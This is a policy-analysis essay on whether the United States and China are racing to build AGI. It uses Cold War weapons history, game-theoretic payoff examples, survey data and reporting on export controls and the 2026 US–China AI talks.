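The West first had strong grounds for suspicion in 1979, when anthrax killed people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry responded by accusing them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention.

The full scale of the programme emerged only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) uses internal documents to trace the Soviet response. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the ministry backed down. After the American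 and British ambassadors protested in May, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Alibek later took the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

American and British officials raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did so quietly to avoid weakening Gorbachev, who denied everything. The United States did not rebuild its own arsenal, and a threat to do so would hardly have been credible because it had no use for one. In the repeated AI race, a cheater holds back if it expects its rival to notice and match it. The United States took years to be sure that the Soviet Union was cheating, and then did not want to match it.

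In November 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy its biological stockpiles and weapon-filling machines because a chemical weapons treaty was likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The armed forces and Biopreparat delayed the work for years, and advanced research continued. Officials were more willing to give up stockpiles and machines that inspectors could easily recognize than research they could explain as medical.

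Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and ordered the programme to end. The generals who ran it had advised him to continue it, and they kept their posts. Russia promised to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators then insisted on lengthy rules and on access to American medical laboratories overseas, and the talks had ended by 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again say that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Countries spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the system in 2001. Leitenberg, who counts 18 years of successful cheating, thinks the rejection destroyed any chance of verification.

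### Finding nothing

The Americans raced against a competitor that had dropped out, while the Soviet Union defected against a rival that was holding back. But Compton and Ovchinnikov both argued that an enemy who could build a new weapon must be building it, and both wanted more money for their own research. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fears were genuine as well as self-serving, and perhaps Ovchinnikov's were too.

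In both cases, failing to find a programme did not prove that there was none. Groves could say that British agents had missed the German plants. Soviet officials who saw emptied American laboratories could say that the work had moved to universities and private companies. Zilinskas reports that this was the explanation then and remains so under Putin.

The evidence was stronger in the German case, because a bomb programme needs factories too large to hide easily, while germ weapons can be made with the same equipment as vaccines. If a search would miss a bomb programme 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists from 50 to 17 percent, as in the example above. If it would miss a germ programme 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 50 to 44 percent. A rival that has stopped making germ weapons therefore has a hard time proving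 it, even if it lets inspectors in. AI falls between the two, since training the largest models requires big data centres, but a research group can improve its algorithms without them.

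## What Americans believe about China's AGI ambitions, and the evidence

Many American officials and technology executives believe that China is racing the United States to build AGI. If they are wrong, the United States could repeat the mistake of the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against a German bomb programme that hardly existed. But if Washington ignores them and they are right, it could repeat its mistake of 1972, when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union, which was already expanding its germ weapons programme.

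In his Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin describes Washington's strategy as based on the belief that the race for AGI is decisive, that the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that the only rational policy is to accelerate as much as possible while denying China chips and technology. Graylin thinks the competition is real but that Washington's picture of it is incomplete.

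### How the belief reached Washington

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. That year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, points out in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that the plan mentions AGI only once, in a phrase about mathematical models. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Ovchinnikov had asked the Soviet leadership for research money in much the same way.

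Others used China to argue against regulation or for military spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Afterwards some senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it could gain lasting dominance.

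In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's planned AI policy and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that commissions and think tanks had urged the government to set up a Manhattan Project for AGI. The first line of the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, declares that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

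By then many in government meant something different by "race". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, the administration's AI chief, said that winning meant the world would run on American rather than Chinese technology. Sacks therefore preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, which Biden officials had tried to prevent.

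A contest for customers does not involve c, the shared loss from a catastrophe that hurrying makes more likely. Each side does best to compete whatever the other does, so neither needs to know whether its rival would hold back. That reasoning does not apply to AGI if the danger is large, but a politician can call both contests a "race" without noticing the difference.

Companies had obvious reasons to encourage the belief. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, now worth more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies they think would help China. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), former Obama official R. David Edelman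 called the race largely an after-the-fact justification for American policy, but a more genuine motive in China.

None of this shows that the belief is false. Compton's warnings in 1942 helped his laboratory, but he probably believed them. Transformer's own main funder, the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and another research centre that the article credits with influencing Biden's policy.

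### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans tend to think China is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey on which country is more advanced in developing AI. It was conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026 with 3,488 adults from a standing panel that represents the adult population.

| Group | China | United States | About equal | Not sure |
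|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| **Republicans and leaners** | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| **Democrats and leaners** | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% |
| **People who use AI chatbots** | 36% | 16% | 20% | 28% |

The government disagrees with the public. In clips played on the Brookings podcast, Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was trailing substantially. Chan testified to a House committee that China's best models were several months or more behind, and Brookings published his testimony as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

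In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks Americans mistake other Chinese strengths for a lead in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though people point to the well-known researchers who have returned to China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

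Pew did not ask what China wants, so its survey cannot show how many Americans believe that China is racing to AGI. But opinions about who is ahead can change which game a person thinks the two countries are playing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner is much more willing than a laggard to match a pause. An American who wrongly thinks the US is behind may therefore oppose matching a Chinese pause when doing so would benefit the US, even if they understand China's aims correctly.

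The survey also suggests that thinking China is ahead does not by itself make people want to race. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead, but 34 percent of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Party loyalties probably explain some of this difference, since Trump has made American leadership in AI one of his themes.

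### The evidence against a Chinese race

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

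Chinese plans support this account. The "AI+" initiative, the main national plan, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, and does not mention AGI. When Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a Politburo study session in 2025, he called it a strategic technology but did not mention AGI either. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a general-purpose technology, and that AGI was not their goal. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that a Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo in late 2025 similarly said that some people in China were interested in AGI but that the idea did not drive Party policy.

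The spending figures also fit. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. The four largest American data centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Much of this case comes from a few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper on which Transformer based its article. Chan wrote the newsletter and the testimony, spoke on the podcast, and is one of the experts Transformer quotes. They also read the same public documents, so they could all be wrong if Beijing were hiding something.

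Chan argues that when Chinese officials use the standard Chinese term for AGI, they mostly mean "general-purpose AI", something less dramatic than Americans mean. His main example is a 2023 article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* that contrasts AGI with AI built for one task. But the passage he quotes also calls AGI "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively. That is fairly close to the American idea, though the passage doesn't suggest that such a system is near or that the first country to build it would win anything.

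### The evidence that China wants AGI

The heads of leading Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Yang Zhilin says he named his company, Moonshot, after the ambition to build AGI. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AI would go beyond AGI to a superintelligence able to improve itself. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than Silicon Valley does, but they lead two of China's most important AI companies.

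Chinese interest in AGI has grown during 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. By November, the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). On the podcast in June, Chan had described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI matters but not that AGI is coming. By November, jacquesthibs thought Chinese companies were becoming AGI-pilled too, though not yet convinced about superintelligence. The two were describing different groups, since Chan was thinking mainly of policymakers.

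The state also pays for some of this work. An institute in Beijing exists to develop AGI, and the government has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund with robotics and other "embodied AI" among its main targets. The money for robots is poor evidence either way about China's AGI ambitions. Analysts usually cite the emphasis on robots as a sign that China is pursuing practical uses instead of AGI, but according to an article in the journal American Affairs, many Chinese supporters of embodied AI think machines will reach AGI only by learning from the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing institute, holds a similar view.

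China's largest state effort is in computer chips. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project but attributes its urgency to American export controls. The chip effort would help China in a race to AGI, but China would also need it if its only goal were a secure supply of chips.

The narrowing quality gap between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence of China's intentions than it may seem. Chinese companies have made real advances in efficiency and have also used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company that wants cheap products for factories and phones has as much reason to do both as one that wants AGI.

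The most careful recent assessment is Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours competing hard with China. Stokes finds China's approach to AGI messy and still developing. He concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. His view counts for more because he isn't arguing for a softer policy. He recommends that the United States rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

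The strongest reason to expect a change is a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's editors presumably think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that belief led some Americans to want to race. The warning is also a reason to be more careful, though the article did not call for a slowdown.

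### Three beliefs that people run together

Americans who say that China is racing to AGI may mean that China wants AGI, that it would accelerate regardless of what the United States did, or that it would use a lead to dominate other countries. Each of these could be true without the others, and each affects the game differently.

| Belief | What it changes in the game Americans see | Does it rule out mutual restraint? |
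|---|---|---|
| China wants AGI | Nothing by itself | No |
| China would accelerate whatever the United States did | The ranking Americans attribute to China | Yes, because China would exploit American restraint |
| China would use a lead to dominate | The value Americans put on coming second | Only if coming second looks bad enough |

In RAND's model, both countries want to be first in either game, so wanting AGI doesn't show which game a country is in. Quotations from Liang and Wu are good evidence that Chinese companies want AGI, but they aren't evidence of what China would do if the United States held back.

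A player with prisoner's dilemma preferences would accelerate whatever its rival does. An American who believes China has these preferences, but who prefers mutual restraint, is in the position that Plous attributed to Washington in the Cold War, and will accelerate. If China would in fact hold back, the result is false suspicion.

This belief is much harder to test than the first. The United States has been accelerating, so nobody has seen how China would respond to American restraint. A Wire China article reports a strong appetite in China for cooperation on AI risks, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome mutual restraint and might then cheat on it.

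Some Chinese statements suggest the opposite. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in late 2026 that development comes first and that fears should not lead to restrictions on progress, according to the Russian news report *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* from Sia.ru. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. In *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times ridiculed a New York Times opinion article's prediction that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies.

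These statements are about what China should do now, while its rival is moving fast. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump made a similar statement in November 2026, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not let anyone "control or stifle" superintelligence. His statement doesn't prove that the United States would keep racing if it were certain China had stopped.

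The evidence that China is not racing complicates this second belief. Officials who think of AI as something like electricity have little reason to hurry towards AGI, or to slow down for fear of it. They put both the prize and the danger low, and which game they are in depends on which is lower. Two speakers at a Beijing conference in early 2026, one of them Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that China could quickly catch up once someone else had developed a technology. If Chinese officials agree, they might put second place at 60 in the example based on RAND's formulas, which makes the speed gain only 8. If they also put the cost of catastrophe at 5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would exploit American restraint even without any great ambition to reach AGI.

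The *Qiushi* article could therefore matter more than any statement about wanting AGI. If it reflects what Chinese leaders think, they see more danger than they used to, which makes a stag hunt more likely. But some Chinese leaders may also have come to believe that the first country to reach an intelligence explosion would gain a lasting lead, which would raise the speed gain as well.

The belief that China would **use a lead to dominate** changes the Americans' own payoffs. If they put the cost of catastrophe at 30 and value second place at 20, as before, they need 53 percent confidence that China will hold back before they do so themselves. If they come to believe that China would use AGI to dominate them and lower the value of second place to −20, they need 80 percent confidence. Below −50, no amount of confidence is enough, because the speed gain exceeds the cost of catastrophe. The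 United States would then have prisoner's dilemma preferences itself and would race even if it knew China was holding back.

The second belief makes restraint look pointless to an American who would prefer it, while the third, if strong enough, changes what the American prefers. Evidence that China would honour an agreement would weaken the second belief but not the third. The third belief can create a prisoner's dilemma only if restraint means a slower pace, not if it means that nobody builds AGI.

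The third belief combines a claim about Chinese intentions with a claim about the technology. The writers who doubt that China is racing say little about its intentions, and Chan notes that China's military has long sought AI for both defence and attack. They say more about the technology. Stokes argues that a country with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, and that this could prove unworkable. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* goes further, arguing that neither country is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony. If that is right, a Chinese wish to dominate would matter less.

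In 2025 RAND held exercises in which participants had to advise the American government after the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The model predicts this, though the exercises tested what participants said they would do, not what a government would do.

The three beliefs affect one another, since a government that wanted to dominate would be more likely to accelerate regardless of what its rival did. But it could still prefer mutual restraint if it was frightened enough of losing control of its own AI, and a government with no such ambition could refuse to slow down because it saw no danger.

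### What a secret race would look like

Chan finds none of three signs that would suggest Beijing was racing secretly. The first would be a rush to import foreign chips, but when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry. The second would be a government takeover of data centres owned by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The third would be a turn to secrecy about models, but Chinese companies have continued to release their most powerful ones for anyone to download.

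The first sign is ambiguous, because a government preparing for a long race might also avoid relying on chips that its rival could cut off. The second is even weaker, because the American government has not taken over its companies' data centres either, and those companies are plainly racing. Anyone looking for a Chinese Manhattan Project may therefore miss a race that private companies run with official encouragement.

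The openness of Chinese models is better evidence, since a country seeking a decisive lead would not normally give its best work to its rival. But a company that is behind can gain customers by giving models away, and outsiders cannot be sure that it has released its best model.

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is racing in secret. The analyst expects each sign to be absent 95 percent of the time if China only wants to spread AI widely, and 60 percent of the time if it is racing in secret. If the three signs are independent, finding none of them lowers the chance of a secret race from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But a government careful enough to hide one sign would probably hide the others. If the three absences count as one piece of evidence, the chance falls only to about 14 percent.

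Adoption figures also don't settle whether China's real aim is to spread AI widely. If it were, one might expect China to lead in using AI, but the surveys compared in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* give contradictory results. One found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States. Hospitals and government offices that rushed to install DeepSeek's models in 2025 often made little use of them, according to Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, a summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article. Some small hospitals still kept patient records on paper. A lack of good software could explain this as easily as a lack of interest, so slow adoption isn't evidence that the official plans are a cover story.

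A better test might be how China uses its computing power. A country mainly trying to spread AI would use most of its chips to run models for customers, while one racing to AGI would use more of them for training and experiments. But a data centre looks much the same from outside in either case. An analyst would have to compare the country's stock of chips and electricity with visible customer demand and look for a large unexplained surplus. Stokes wants the United States to develop ways to track such inputs and to watch for key thresholds in performance. He also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a single observable event.

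Even a perfect inventory would show only whether China was racing, not whether it would keep racing if the United States stopped. To test that, the United States would first have to slow down in some visible and limited way.

Chinese aims may also change. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. An American who expects this could accept everything Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh say about the present and still want to accelerate. In the Cold War, American suspicion of Soviet aims may have outlasted the Soviet preferences that had justified it. American suspicion of China may instead have come before the aims it attributes to China, and American policy could help bring those aims about.

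### What each mistake would cost

The United States could race needlessly when China would have held back, or hold back while China raced in secret and overtook it. With a catastrophe cost of 30, the US payoff per round is 60 if both countries hold back, 46 if it races alone, 30 if both race and 14 if it holds back alone.

Suppose the race lasts ten rounds, China responds to a needless American race from the second round on, and the United States takes three rounds to notice a secret Chinese race. The United States then loses 284 points in total if it races needlessly and 48 if it holds back while China races in secret, so it should hold back unless it thinks the chance of a secret race is above 86 percent. If being overtaken also did permanent harm worth another 500 points, that threshold would fall to 34 percent.

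Most of the disagreement is about that last number, which depends on how much harm a Chinese lead would do and whether the United States could recover from it. Anyone who believes AGI will arrive suddenly and give its owner lasting dominance will set the number very high, and can then justify racing against a rival that probably isn't racing, as Groves did.

The United States' current lead gives it some protection. Chinese companies have far less computing power, so a secret project would need either many chips, which would be hard to hide, or a breakthrough in efficiency, which would be easier to hide. Some Chinese progress also depends on American progress, because distillation requires a better model to copy. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies that rely on distillation would slow down somewhat too, even if their government did not intend to hold back.

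A needless race would do harm beyond the lost safety. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman asked whether American restrictions had strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted China to make all its own chips, creating a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He thought we may never know. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the American AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

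## What Beijing believes about American aims, and the 2026 talks

Chinese officials believe the United States wants to lead the world in AI and is holding China back to do so. American leaders say much of this themselves. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In July Trump spoke of a goal to "dominate the future" and said whoever won the AI race would probably "win. Period", as Seth and Quaggin report in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

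So a Chinese official who thinks Washington wants to be first is right. But as with American beliefs about China, wanting to be first is different from being willing to accelerate regardless of what the rival does, and from planning to use a lead to dominate. Public statements from Beijing seldom distinguish between the three.

### How officials and scholars describe American policy

The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports especially sharp accusations in September 2026. The FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States was trying to monopolise the AI industry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "certain nations" were using their advantages in AI to hinder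 innovation elsewhere.

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai give a more careful account in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They too think American debate revolves around keeping dominance and preventing China from catching up. But they see a divided country, in which chip companies want Chinese customers, Congress wants tighter controls, and the president contradicts himself about whether he discussed chips with Xi. Their account conflicts with the official line, because a government that cannot settle its own policy is less threatening than one carrying out a plan.

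Official accusations are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. A government that saw the American controls as a frightened reaction would still call them an attempt at monopoly, since the accusation is easy to make and may win sympathy abroad. Company leaders have been plainer about the controls' effects. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

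### Export controls as a signal

American officials say the October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are defensive because advanced chips could strengthen China's military. But a month earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had abandoned the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. He could have said this out of fear of Chinese weapons or out of a desire for permanent supremacy.

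The AI race example with c, the cost of hurrying, at 30 shows why the controls look threatening even if the motive is fear. Suppose the controls raise the American chance of arriving first from 50 to 70 percent when both countries go at the same pace. Suppose also that this chance is 85 percent if only the United States accelerates and 50 percent if only China does. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

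| Outcome | Equal access to chips | With American controls |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60, 60 | 76, 44 |
| Only the United States accelerates | 46, 14 | 58, 2 |
| Only China accelerates | 14, 46 | 30, 30 |
| Both accelerate | 30, 30 | 46, 14 |

Both countries still have stag hunt preferences, so the controls do not by themselves turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. The controls also protect the United States against misplaced trust, since holding back alone now gets it 30 instead of 14. By Jervis's reasoning, a less vulnerable United States can more safely wait to see what China does.

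China, however, is worse off in every row. Under the controls, mutual restraint is worth 44 to it, less than the 46 it would have got by accelerating alone before them. This is a nearly pure security dilemma, because the controls make one side safer only by making the other weaker.

The controls are weaker evidence of American aims if Beijing thinks Washington is afraid. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance that the United States seeks domination at 50 percent, and thinks a United States that did so would impose the controls 95 percent of the time. If it thinks a frightened but peaceable United States would impose them 90 percent of the time, its estimate rises only to 51 percent. If it thinks a peaceable United States would be unafraid and impose them only 30 percent of the time, its estimate rises to 76 percent.

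Chinese officials who take their country's peaceful intentions for granted will tend towards the second calculation, because they see nothing for the Americans to fear and so look for another motive. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun treated the fear as manufactured when he dismissed American warnings about a Chinese lead as "fearmongering". Dean Acheson reasoned the same way about China in 1950.

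### What China did next

China responded in part with its own export controls. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules again, Beijing banned the export of both metals and of antimony to the United States. Americans who already distrusted China could take this as proof that it would use any dependence as a weapon, which is what the Chinese had concluded about the United States from the chip controls.

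China's larger response was to build chips at home. Chinese companies made more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, shipped in China in 2025. The Fudan scholars add that DeepSeek's V4 model runs on several kinds of Chinese chip, including Huawei's. In the example, catching up in chips raises the value of mutual restraint to China from 44 to 60, a gain of 16 points. If Beijing values second place at −20 because it thinks the United States would use a lead to dominate it, the gain is 24 points. Self-reliance therefore benefits China even if it wants to negotiate a slowdown.

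China set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the controls, and would have wanted its own chip industry without them. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Washington's later attempt to relax the controls shows how differently the two sides could interpret the same act. In January 2026 it issued rules for selling Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the best. By May, according to a Reuters report that the Fudan scholars cite, it had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. But the rules required sellers to pay the American government part of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with them or install a back door.

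By late May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own. The Fudan scholars reply that American conditions helped cause this reluctance. Bessent repeated Trump's explanation in November, citing a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers "as they try to build out their own chip stack" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

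Both explanations are probably true. Beijing does want to protect its chip industry, and it had good reason not to build data centres that depended on chips Washington could cut off. Turning down chips that its companies need hurts China, so it is better evidence of real distrust than any editorial. But a government that mainly wanted to help Huawei would have turned them down too.

### American safety proposals as containment

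Beijing views American calls for caution with the same suspicion. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

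The state newspaper Global Times answered the next day in an editorial, which Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The editorial said the plan would first choke off China to widen the gap, and only then offer conditional talks on slowing down together. It said the real purpose was to preserve Washington's monopoly on frontier AI.

This is a fair description of the order of steps. The table also supports the complaint that the order matters, since a slowdown that begins after the controls have worked gives the United States 76 and China 44. But the claim about motive does not follow, because someone who sincerely feared both losing control of AI and being overtaken during a slowdown would propose the same sequence. Amodei wrote that pacing the whole world would require cooperation with China.

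The editorial also treated a company's proposal as part of an American strategy. On the day Guo criticised the essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Beijing was objecting to a plan the American president had rejected. Jervis warned of this tendency to see a rival as more coordinated than it is.

Washington's next step made the Chinese reading look more plausible. On 16 November it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips in third countries. This was one of the measures Amodei had requested, but Washington did not adopt the slowdown that was supposed to accompany them.

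Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks each side wants to keep the other from holding a technological chokepoint over it. She says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the computing power that frontier models need.

### Chinese fears about AI itself

The same Global Times editorial acknowledged that rapid progress in AI had brought a danger of losing control, which it called a problem for all humanity, and argued that excluding China would make the danger worse. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Together with the *Qiushi* warning about an intelligence explosion, this suggests that loss of control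 is now an acceptable subject in official Chinese discussion, though none of these statements commits China to slowing its AI development.

In his essay, the security minister Chen Yixin warned of a different danger, that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system. He added that some nations and organisations could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacks, and he had American models in mind. In RAND's terms, Chen's danger lowers the value of coming second and favours speed, whereas a general danger of losing control raises c and favours restraint.

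Bessent makes a matching argument. In Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, he calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Each government therefore has a senior official who equates the threat from AI with the other country's AI. When the two sides agree that the technology is dangerous, they may not be agreeing about c.

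### The talks from May to November

Officials from the two governments had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments held no second round of talks after Trump returned to office.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to restart government talks on AI. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". The Fudan scholars, however, took his phrase "the two AI superpowers" as Washington's first public acknowledgement that China was a peer, and cited a test in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. Bessent's account follows the deterrence model, in which strength makes a rival willing to negotiate. The scholars' account implies that China agreed to talk as an equal and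 that pressure could make it withdraw.

Bessent also said the protocol should keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments can easily support this because it requires neither to restrain itself. But he added that the United States would put its own values into AI practices and spread them around the world, which the Fudan scholars read as a bid to set global rules.

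Xi came to Washington on 24 September. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. It said both sides had accepted the new name, but Beijing's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The new name may be mostly a courtesy to Trump. The two names could also hide a disagreement about what the talks should cover, since Chinese officials who want to discuss factories and public services may not want an agenda built around superintelligence.

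Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to set up the channel, and he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

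The rule on remote access came six days later. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that it requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Bessent's own department directed and wrote it with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

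A suspicious Chinese official could easily conclude that the talks were cover for American pressure on China, since Bessent was responsible for both. But Bessent had said openly in New York that the two countries would go on competing while they managed the risks.

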